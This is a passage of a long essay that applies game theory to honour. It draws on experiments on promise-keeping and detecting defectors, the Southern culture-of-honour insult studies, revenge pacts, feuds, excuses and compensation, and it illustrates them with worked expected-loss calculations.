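In 1993 Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested how well strangers can predict whether others will cooperate. Ninety-nine students talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing that each would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. They could promise to cooperate, but nobody enforced the promises. Each student then chose how to play and predicted what the other two would do. About 74% of choices were to cooperate. Predictions of cooperation were right 81% of the time, and predictions of defection were right 57% of the time, although only 26% of choices were defections.

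The students therefore did much better than chance at spotting defectors, but perhaps not well enough to make honour the better choice. Their figures imply that they expected cooperation from about 89% of those who cooperated and about 60% of those who defected. If confiders trusted people at these rates, an honourable person would expect 0.89*b* and a cheat 0.60(*b* + *t*). Honour would be better only if *t* were less than about 0.48*b*, so with *b* = 10, a temptation of 5 is already slightly too large. Half an hour with a stranger is a harsh test, though, since people usually confide in someone they have known for years.

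Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, tried to repeat the result. In the first of their three new studies, 60 people made 168 predictions and did no better than chance. They then combined their studies with the original and two earlier replications, for a total of about 700 people and nearly 1,400 predictions. In the combined data, people predicted one another's choices better than chance after a short conversation, even when would-be defectors had a reason to deceive them, which is good evidence that the ability exists. But any accuracy above a coin toss is better than chance, and the confider with 40 to lose needs to be right four times out of five.

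The ability may also depend on what people talk about. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013) reports a study in which 105 students chatted in groups of three for ten minutes, not knowing that a game would follow. About two-thirds of their later choices were to cooperate, but the students could not predict which. Gestures that earlier researchers had linked to untrustworthiness, such as crossing one's arms or touching one's face, didn't predict defection either. When players know about a game beforehand, they make promises about it and their partners can try to judge whether those promises are sincere, which is closer to the position of a friend who asks whether you can keep a secret and watches your face as you answer.

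Some people are also good at looking honest. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* reports that people choosing partners rejected intending cooperators more often than intending defectors. The experimenters had expected them to do no better than chance, but they did worse. In the model of the secret, this means *r* is below one half, so honour is never worthwhile, however small the temptation.

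Such mimics are the main theoretical problem for Frank's account. If a blush or a warm smile earns trust, then, as Manson and colleagues explain, any mutation that let defectors produce the same signal as easily as cooperators would spread. Making the signal harder for defectors to fake only delays this. They also mention a possible endless contest between better liars and more sceptical listeners, which could leave a population with frequent cooperation and occasional exploitation.

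### Why people keep promises nobody can check

If others can recognise honour, there must be something in honourable people to recognise. Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg looked for it in *Promises and Partnership* (2006), using a two-player game. The first player can opt out, which gives each player $5, or trust the second player. If she trusts him, he can take $14 and leave her nothing, or take $10 and leave her a 5/6 chance of $12 and a 1/6 chance of nothing. A first player who trusts and gets nothing therefore can't tell whether he cheated her or she was unlucky.

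When the players couldn't communicate, 56% of first players trusted their partners, and 44% of second players took $10 rather than cheating for $14. When the second player could first send a written message, often a promise, these figures rose to 74% and 67%. If we model honour as keeping a secret, being trusted is worth $5 to the second player and cheating adds $4, so honour pays if first players can judge him with more than 64% accuracy. The notes helped both sides, even though the first player had only a stranger's note to judge by.

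Charness and Dufwenberg explained this by guilt. A promise raises the other person's expectations, and people feel bad about disappointing them. Christoph Vanberg tested this explanation in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008) by giving half of the players a new partner after they had exchanged messages. The second player was told about the change and could read any promise his new partner had received from her previous one. His new partner wasn't told, so she expected as much from him as his original partner would have. About three-quarters of promisers behaved well towards the person they had promised, but only slightly more than half did so towards somebody who had received the promise from another player. People seem to care about keeping their own word, not just about what others expect.

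Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer found in *Promises and Expectations* (2017) that expectations matter as well. They varied how much the recipient of a promise could expect from it, and promisers kept their word more often when the recipient was counting on it more. Both motives could be tastes of the kind that Frank described. Vanberg's result also fits a constraint, since a promise binds only the person who made it. The experiments can't distinguish a taste from a constraint, because only a few dollars were at stake and the bribe never rose high enough to show whether those who kept their word would have broken it for more money.

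### Duress, wrongdoing and release

Honourable people don't treat every promise alike. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith discussed a traveller who saves his life by promising money to a highwayman. Smith held that the traveller owes the promise some regard and that breaking it always brings some dishonour, but that a man who gave up £100,000 to keep his word to a thief would look absurd. If Smith is right, there is a sum above which an honourable person would break a promise, at least when it was extorted.

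Under general pre-commitment, whether to keep forced promises depends on how the person making the threat would respond to each policy. If a robber will take the $100 in your pocket unless he believes your promise to send him $5,000, you are better off being known to break forced promises. But Schelling's kidnapper will free his prisoner only if he trusts the prisoner to stay silent. Suppose the prisoner loses 1,000,000 units of utility by dying and 1,000 by staying silent, and the kidnapper kills one in ten of the prisoners he can't trust. A person who breaks forced promises then loses an average of 100,000 per kidnapping, compared with 1,000 for a person who keeps them. Keeping them is the better policy unless it makes kidnappers more than a hundred times as likely to choose you. General pre-commitment therefore gives no single answer on whether to keep promises made under duress, whereas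 most codes of honour and nearly all legal systems do.

The Prindle Institute, an American centre for ethics, suggests that a promise of secrecy has a limited scope. If the secret turns out to be that your friend committed murder, nobody could reasonably expect you to keep it. This idea is attractive because it lets you tell the police without breaking your word. It also fits the policy view if your friend understood the limit, because he then trusted you to keep only less serious secrets.

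Yudkowsky's example of a priest shows how limiting secrecy can lead to more deaths. Suppose every killer would confess to a priest who never tells, and the priest could talk one in ten of them out of killing again. If priests reported killers to the police, they could stop only those who confessed without knowing this. Silence prevents more deaths if fewer than one killer in ten would make that mistake. The figures are invented, but the example shows why the right choice can differ between a priest, who is known to keep confessions secret, and a friend who has never said what he would do about a murder.

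Public rules can settle the scope of a promise of secrecy in advance. An English judge can order a witness to reveal what someone told him in confidence, and can fine or imprison him if he refuses on grounds of honour. In much of the United States, therapists may or must give a warning if a patient seriously threatens to kill someone. A confider who knows these rules can take them into account before speaking. An exception that the keeper invents afterwards is harder to justify. One commenter under MinibearRex's post didn't want every promise to carry the clause "unless my future self decides the promise is stupid", because an oath with that clause would be worth very little. On this view, someone who has made a stupid promise must choose between acting stupidly and acting dishonourably, and has only himself to blame.

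The friend who confided in you can also release you. If she says you may tell, telling betrays nobody, and other people have no reason to trust you less. Accepting releases also makes you more useful to her, because she can change her mind. But a buyer who can't bribe you may threaten her until she releases you, or forge a letter from her. So when she confides in you, she would want you to be someone who checks with her in private before telling.

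She may even want to rule out release, as Parfit's Russian nobleman did with the promise he asked of his wife. Parfit suggested that the wife might later feel bound to the young man she had made the promise to, and believe that her middle-aged husband could not release her on his behalf. If she is right, nobody can release her. A friend who is keeping a secret is in the same position if its owner dies without releasing her. Under the rule, she should ask what he would have needed to believe about her to be willing to tell her the secret.

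## Modelling honour as avenging a comrade

Avenging a murdered comrade differs from keeping a friend's secret in three ways. Your comrade is dead, so he can't thank you, reproach you or release you from the obligation, whereas a friend whose secret you sell is still there to suffer for it. You may die taking revenge, while keeping the secret only means forgoing a bribe. Keeping the secret also gives your friend exactly what she wanted, but your comrade wanted your threat of revenge to keep him alive, and it has already failed.

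### Intending what you would have no reason to do

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, examined threats of this kind five years before he published the toxin puzzle. His main example is a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, because its rival would probably discover a bluff through leaks or spies. If the rival attacked anyway, retaliation would punish the leaders responsible but also kill millions of innocent people, and it might destroy the human race. The nation would therefore have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out its threat.

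Kavka drew three conclusions that each conflict with a common belief about morality. It can be right to form an intention that would be wrong to carry out. A fully rational and good person can't form such an intention, because he sees that he would have conclusive reasons not to act on it. It may therefore be right for him to try to corrupt himself, for instance through re-education that makes him care more about retribution than about innocent lives. Kavka also argued that it may be wrong for a vengeful person, who already has the intention, to reform while that intention is preventing a disaster.

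Revenge for a comrade is a milder case, because it need not harm anyone innocent, but the threat of it also has to be credible. Strategists suggest making a threat credible by giving control of the punishment to a machine or to someone known to want it badly. Kavka added the option of giving control to your own future self, after changing yourself so that you will be willing to carry it out. Comrades need both another willing person and a changed future self. Each has to rely on the other for revenge, since a dead man can't avenge himself, and each has to become someone who will still act when the other is dead.

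Philosophers disagree about whether a good reason for making a threat is also a reason for carrying it out. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, says that Kavka and David Lewis treat these as separate questions, while he and Gauthier hold that carrying out a justified threat needs no further justification. General pre-commitment matches Dworkin and Gauthier's view. Suppose a nuclear attack does 100 units of harm, retaliation would do another 100, and the intention to retaliate cuts the chance of an attack from 20% to 1%. This policy reduces the expected harm from 20 to 2, so general pre-commitment requires retaliation even though it would double the destruction, which most people find much harder to accept than killing a murderer.

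*Devils Bargains*, a reply to Kavka, points out that forming such an intention may be wrong for other reasons: it may be too risky, it may damage relations between the two sides, and there may be better ways to dissuade an attacker. A comparison of policies can take all of this into account, as long as it includes every policy that might prevent the attack.

### A pact between two comrades

Suppose two comrades each face a 20% risk of murder. Being murdered is a loss of 100, and avenging the other is a loss of 20. Without a pact, each has an expected loss of 20. They publicly agree that if either is murdered, the other will kill the murderer. If this cuts the risk to 5%, each has an expected loss of 5 from his own death and 1 from having to avenge the other (5% × 20), so his total expected loss falls from 20 to 6. This ignores the small chance that both are murdered, which would leave nobody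 to take revenge.

If the risk under the pact is *x*, each expects to lose 100*x* + 20*x*. This is less than 20 only if *x* is below 1/6, or about 16.7%, so the pact has to remove more than a sixth of the original risk. The required reduction is larger if the avenger loses more by taking revenge.

| Cost of avenging | Risk below which the pact pays |
|---|---|
| 20 | 16.7% |
| 50 | 13.3% |
| 100 | 10% |
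| 300 | 5% |

Once one comrade is dead, the survivor loses 20 by taking revenge and nothing by staying at home. He may also have a good argument that revenge on this particular killer is pointless. Suppose the pact deters everyone who knows about it and thinks ahead. The remaining 5% risk then comes entirely from people who were too drunk or angry to care, or who had never heard of the pact, so every killer is someone the threat could not have stopped. The better the pact works, the larger the share of such killers. But if the survivor spares them all, a calculating killer can start a drunken quarrel and expect to be spared too. The survivor can safely spare only killers whom he can reliably tell apart from the calculating ones.

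### When the killer could not have known

Suppose that only a share *k* of would-be killers know about the pact, and that the others behave as if it didn't exist. The risk is then 20% minus 15*k* percentage points, and the pact reduces each comrade's expected loss only if *k* is above about 22%. If nobody knows, each comrade still faces a 20% risk, and the prospect of having to avenge the other raises the expected loss from 20 to 24.

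A secret pact may still benefit strangers. Other would-be killers who hear about the revenge will suspect that their own intended victims have avengers, whether or not those victims made a pact. But this benefit to strangers gives the comrades no reason to make a secret pact if they care only about themselves.

A killer who has never heard of you may still know that people in your line of work avenge one another. He is then predicting the behaviour of a group. If he bases his prediction on the record of a thousand people, your own conduct hardly changes it. Under causal decision theory, you could therefore enjoy the protection and leave revenge to the other 999. A timeless agent would also count the effects of the others' choices if they decided by the same reasoning, like copies of one program, but most people have little reason to think that their colleagues reason so similarly.

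Your comrade may have been a predictor too. If he joined you on a dangerous job because he expected you to avenge him, your disposition to avenge him gained you his help. You then owe him revenge for the same reason that you owe your friend silence, even if no killer knew of your disposition.

### Leaving revenge to others

Suppose the dead man had four surviving comrades, and leaving his murder unavenged would raise each one's risk from 5% back to 20%, a loss of 15 each. Together they would lose 60 if nobody acted, while a single avenger would lose only 20. Yet none of them gains by being the avenger, because vengeance would spare him a loss of only 15.

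If revenge cost only 10, each survivor would rather take it himself than have nobody take it, but he would prefer that one of the others did. In the equilibrium where they all act with the same probability, nobody takes revenge 44% of the time when there are two survivors and 58% of the time when there are four. Someone with many friends may therefore be less likely to be avenged than someone with two.

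A pact between two people avoids this problem because it specifies who must act. But the survivor can still hope that the victim's brother takes revenge first, or wait for a safer opportunity. Unless the pact sets a deadline, he can delay for the rest of his life without ever deciding to break his word.

### Why an insult might matter

People can't easily tell whether someone would avenge a murder before one happens, so they may judge him by how he responds to smaller wrongs. A review by Uskul, Cross and colleagues (2024) describes cultures of honour in which men needed a reputation for quick retaliation to deter thieves. Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues explain the honour norms of the American South this way in *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (1996). Many settlers kept herds, which are easy to steal, and law enforcement was weak, corrupt or far away. A man who let an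 insult pass showed that he was an easy target.

O'Neill's *Honor, Symbols, and War* (1999) uses game theory to study honour, face, insults and apologies in international conflict. A game with invented payoffs shows how an insult can serve as a test. A thief gains 10 from robbing someone who gives in and loses 30 from robbing someone who fights, and half of his possible victims are fighters. If he robs people at random, he loses 10 on average. If he insults each person first, loses 2 when a fighter hits back, and robs only those who do nothing, he gains 4 on average. A man who would fight for his property but ignores insults will have to fight the thief anyway, so he does better to answer the insult if that harms him less than the later fight would.

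### The insult experiments

Cohen and colleagues tested whether southerners still respond to insults in this way. Their subjects were white male students at the University of Michigan who had grown up in the North or the South. A man working for the experimenters bumped into the student in a corridor and called him an "asshole". In the first experiment, with 83 students, observers judged 85% of the insulted southerners to be at least as angry as they were amused, compared with 35% of the insulted northerners.

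The students then wrote an ending for a story in which a man repeatedly makes passes at someone else's fiancée. Among southerners, 75% of those who had been insulted wrote an ending with violence or a threat of it, compared with 20% of the rest. The figures for northerners were 41% and 55%. The insult did not make southerners more hostile in tasks unrelated to insults, such as completing words or judging facial expressions.

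In the second experiment, with 173 students, Cohen and colleagues measured hormones in saliva. Cortisol, which rises under stress, went up by 79% in insulted southerners and by 33% to 42% in the other groups. Testosterone rose by 12% in insulted southerners and by 4% to 6% in the others. Some students knew that two other people had seen the insult, while others had no witnesses. Cohen and colleagues expected stronger reactions when there were witnesses, but didn't find them. This suggests that a sense of honour doesn't depend on calculating what an audience will think, though the experiment included only 62 southerners.

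The third experiment resembled the game of Chicken. A large man walked down the middle of a corridor towards each student. According to a textbook account quoted in Replication Index's *Social Psychology Textbook audiT* (2019), southerners usually stepped aside about 9 feet away from him, but only about 3 feet away if they had just been insulted. Northerners stepped aside at about 5 feet whether or not they had been insulted.

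Replication Index accepts that this last result is statistically clear but finds the others weak. The difference in anger in the first experiment was not statistically significant, and the hormone results were only just significant. The textbook also left out several measures on which the insult had no effect. As of 2019, the critic knew of no direct replication.

*A Bumpy Train Ride* (IJzerman, van Dijk and Gallucci, 2007) reports a modified version of the experiment with 42 male train passengers in the Netherlands. A confederate bumped into half of them and said "Hey, watch it!" All the passengers rated statements about honour, such as "My honor is my reputation". Among the insulted men, those who cared strongly about honour looked angrier than those who didn't (about 6.0 against 3.5 on a seven-point scale) and less afraid (2.6 against 3.8). This connects the reaction to how much men care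 about honour rather than to where they come from, but only 21 men were insulted, and the observers rated expressions rather than any act of revenge.

None of these experiments involved avenging someone else. Some evidence suggests that American institutions tolerate violence over honour. In *Field Experiments Examining the Culture of Honor*, Nisbett and Cohen sent employers letters from job applicants who had supposedly killed someone in a conflict over honour. Companies in the South and West responded with more understanding than those in the North. Such tolerance lowers the penalty for revenge, which makes an avenger's threat more credible.

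Honour may also lead to deaths. Cohen and colleagues report that white men in the South commit more homicides than those in the North, but only in killings that arise from arguments or other conflicts, not in those committed during crimes such as robbery. That pattern fits a code that requires people to answer insults, though we can't tell from it how many murders the code prevented when the South had little law enforcement.

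### A simulated honour culture

*The Evolutionary Basis of Honor Cultures* (Nowak et al., 2016) uses a simulation to study when honour survives. The simulation places agents on a 100 by 100 grid and divides them equally among four strategies. Aggressive agents attack those who seem weaker. Honour agents always fight back, even against someone stronger. "Rational" agents fight back only if they are stronger, and "interest" agents call the police. Fighting uses up strength, agents who become too weak die, and new agents usually copy the strategy of one of the dead agent's contacts.

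Nowak and colleagues ran 55,000 simulations of 50,000 steps each, varying how often the police responded effectively and how much strength an agent needed to survive. Honour agents survived in large numbers when the police were ineffective, but became rare once the police responded effectively more than half the time. In simulations without honour agents, only aggressive agents survived when the police were ineffective.

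When police were weak, the strategies rose and fell in a cycle. Honour agents drove out the aggressive agents. Rational agents then replaced most of the honour agents because, like survivors who leave revenge to someone else, they enjoyed the same peace without fighting battles they would lose. Once few honour agents were left, the aggressive agents returned.

Honour agents did well only because others could learn about their conduct. When Nowak and colleagues fixed each agent's reputation at the start, honour agents almost disappeared. However, the simulation assumes that everyone knows everyone else's reputation and that a victim who fights and loses still gains reputation. Both assumptions favour honour. The honour agents also defend only themselves, so the results support fighting back against an attacker more than they support avenging the dead.

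### Feuds and mistaken blame

Putting the loss from the pact at only 1 assumes that the killer's friends do nothing. Suppose instead that each killing, by either side, leads to a reprisal killing with probability 0.8. One killing then leads on average to 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + ... = 4 more. If the probability is 0.5, the average is one more, and if it is 0.9, the average is nine.

If the killer's friends kill the avenger with probability 0.8, his expected loss from taking revenge is 20 + 80 = 100. The pact is then worthwhile only if it brings the risk below 10%, so a risk of 5% is still low enough. Families have more to lose, because the feud can continue after the first avenger is dead. If a family always avenges the first murder and each later killing has an 80% chance of being avenged, the family can expect to lose another 2.2 members and carry out 2.8 reprisals. Its total expected loss from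 each first murder is about 378, so the policy is worthwhile only if it brings the risk below about 5.3%.

The threat of revenge that deterred the first killers may not deter the second side from retaliating, because the second side may also have promised to avenge its dead whatever the consequences. The commitment that helps each side deter murderers also makes it disregard the other side's threats, as when two drivers in Chicken have both committed to going straight.

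Mistaken blame can start a feud where there was no murder. If a man dies in an accident and his comrade kills an innocent suspect, the suspect's family sees an unprovoked murder and has its own duty of revenge. An outsider who wants to harm two families can also kill a member of one and leave evidence against the other.

Careless revenge even weakens deterrence. Suppose a would-be killer gains 30 from a murder and loses 100 if an avenger kills him, which happens half the time. His expected loss of 50 exceeds his gain, so he is deterred. But if the avenger is so careless that this man would have a 25% chance of being killed even if he were innocent, the murder raises his risk only from 25% to 50%. That adds an expected loss of 25, less than his gain, so he is no longer deterred. General pre-commitment would therefore include a standard of proof, even if it let some guilty people escape.

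### Which excuses to accept

The killer may admit what he did and offer an excuse. Alexander (2010) holds in *Eight Short Studies on Excuses* that anyone who accepts an excuse commits himself to accepting every equally good one. The slipped finger and the bereaved student are examples from the essay. In another, a student who hands in his paper late because of a big football match points out that hardly anyone else could give that excuse. The teacher refuses it because other students could give equally good ones, such as a concert or a visiting brother.

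A further example, closer to revenge, is a man who finds his wife in bed with someone else and kills the lover. He argues that no punishment could deter a husband in such a rage. The judge doesn't entirely believe him but gives him a lighter sentence. If the husband is right, punishing people like him saves nobody. But people who could control themselves may try less hard to do so if they expect leniency.

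The survivor of a pact also has a motive to believe bad excuses, because believing them saves him 20. Alexander describes a dictator who invades a neighbouring country and claims that a few lost prospectors were spies. The countries that would bear the burden of punishing him decide that they believe him enough to stay out. Schelling pointed out that both sides gain by undoing a threat that has failed. The survivor and the killer may therefore both welcome an excuse that other would-be killers will not believe.

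Under the rule, the survivor accepts an excuse only if, before the murder, they would have wanted to be committed to accepting it. That depends mainly on who else could use the excuse.

| Excuse | Who else could use it | Accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| "He attacked me first" | Anyone who kills without witnesses | Yes, with good evidence |
| "I was drunk" | Anyone who drinks before a murder | No |
| "I was insane" | Few people, if it is hard to fake | Yes |
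| "I didn't know he had a comrade" | Almost anyone who kills a stranger | Rarely |
| "It was an accident" | Anyone who can stage one | It depends on the cost of revenge |

Accidents are the hardest case. Suppose each comrade has a 2% chance of dying through someone else's carelessness, but only a 1% chance if people know that the survivor avenges accidents too. Each comrade expects to lose 2 if the survivor forgives accidents, but only 1.2 if he avenges them (1 from his own death and 0.2 from avenging the other). By this calculation they should avenge accidents, which most people would find monstrous. However, if the loss from taking revenge is greater than 100, as it easily can be when revenge starts a feud, forgiving accidents is better, at least when nobody fakes them.

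The survivor could secretly forgive one killer and tell everyone that he is still looking for him. Alexander considers such private exceptions "devil's bargains" to some degree, because people who can predict them will exploit them. For example, a killer who knew the survivor well would ask for a private meeting.

### Compensation, proportion and arbitration

The pact so far offers only revenge or forgiveness. Compensation is a third option, and it can deter murder without another killing. If a would-be killer gains 30 from a murder and has to pay compensation half the time, a payment of more than 60 will deter him. The survivor doesn't have to risk his life to collect it from a killer who pays willingly, and the killer's family has no death to avenge.

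The comrades have to set the price in advance. After a murder, the killer would pay up to 100 to stay alive, but the survivor would accept even a token payment rather than spend 20 on revenge. A killer who foresees this will offer very little. The survivor must still be willing to take revenge on anyone who refuses to pay. The same price for everyone may not deter the rich, so it should depend on what the killer can afford. The payment should probably go to the dead man's family, because otherwise the survivor would profit from his comrade's murder.

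Honour codes can include such terms. Cohen and colleagues cite Brearley, who argued in 1934 that in much of the South it was impossible to convict a man for killing someone who had insulted him, if he had warned that he would do so unless the other man retracted the insult or paid compensation. That custom gave the other man a chance to avoid violence, though on very harsh terms.

Another amendment makes the response proportionate to the wrong. A commenter under *Eight Short Studies On Excuses* recommended that the teacher take off marks for each day a paper is late, making the penalty "a curve instead of a cliff". The offender then gains less by arguing about which side of the line he is on.

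Proportionate revenge can escalate because people tend to overestimate their own injuries. If each side tries to return exactly the harm it has suffered but overestimates it by a fifth, an injury of 100 leads to one of 120, then 144, growing without limit. If each side aims to return only half, it actually returns 60% each time, and the later injuries add up to 150. But a reprisal of 50 is too small to deter the would-be killer, who has an even chance of escaping it and gains 30 from the murder. Deterring him takes a reprisal of just over 60. If both sides aim to return just over 60% of each injury and still overestimate by a fifth, the later injuries add up to about 260. The comrades therefore have to choose between weaker deterrence and longer feuds.

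Arbitration helps with mistaken blame as well as feuds. Both sides agree in advance to let an outsider decide who was responsible and what he owes. If this reduces the chance that each killing is avenged from 0.8 to 0.2, the average number of further killings that follow from one killing falls from 4 to 0.25. The losing side has a reason to reject the verdict, so arbitration needs either someone to enforce it or people who keep their word when they lose. Honour can motivate people to keep their word, provided that the code counts accepting a fair verdict as honourable.

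### Where honour asks for more than the rule

Under general pre-commitment, the comrades would adopt whichever version of the pact was best before either of them died. Many honour codes are stricter. They may require revenge even if the pact was secret and nobody relied on it, forbid the survivor to accept money for his comrade's life, or require him to deal with the killer himself even where the police are effective. Comrades thinking only of their own interests would have wanted an exception in each of these cases.

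Codes can also demand too much over small matters. Allen (2006) lists "coolness of manner" among the slights over which men fought duels. Answering an insult can show a thief that you will fight, but a duel with a 10% chance of death carries an expected loss of 10 on the scale used for the pact. It is worth fighting only if you would lose more by ignoring the slight. Where refusing a challenge ruins a man, he may well lose more by refusing, but the code itself has then created most of that loss.

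A defender of the stricter code can answer that exceptions are hard for outsiders to check. If the survivor may stay at home whenever he judges that revenge would have deterred nobody, would-be killers will expect him to reach that judgement often. A code without exceptions sometimes wastes lives, but it is easier to recognise and leaves less room for self-deception. The comrades would still prefer to allow exceptions that others can verify, such as when the killer was a small child or when an arbitrator accepted by both sides has given a verdict.

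The self-interested version of the rule can also be crueller than honour. If murderers care more about their children than about themselves, threatening the children may deter more murders than threatening the murderer. Two comrades who cared only about their own safety might therefore want to commit themselves to killing the children. A code of honour that forbids this gives up some protection, and the comrades could justify it only if they cared about the children for the children's sake.
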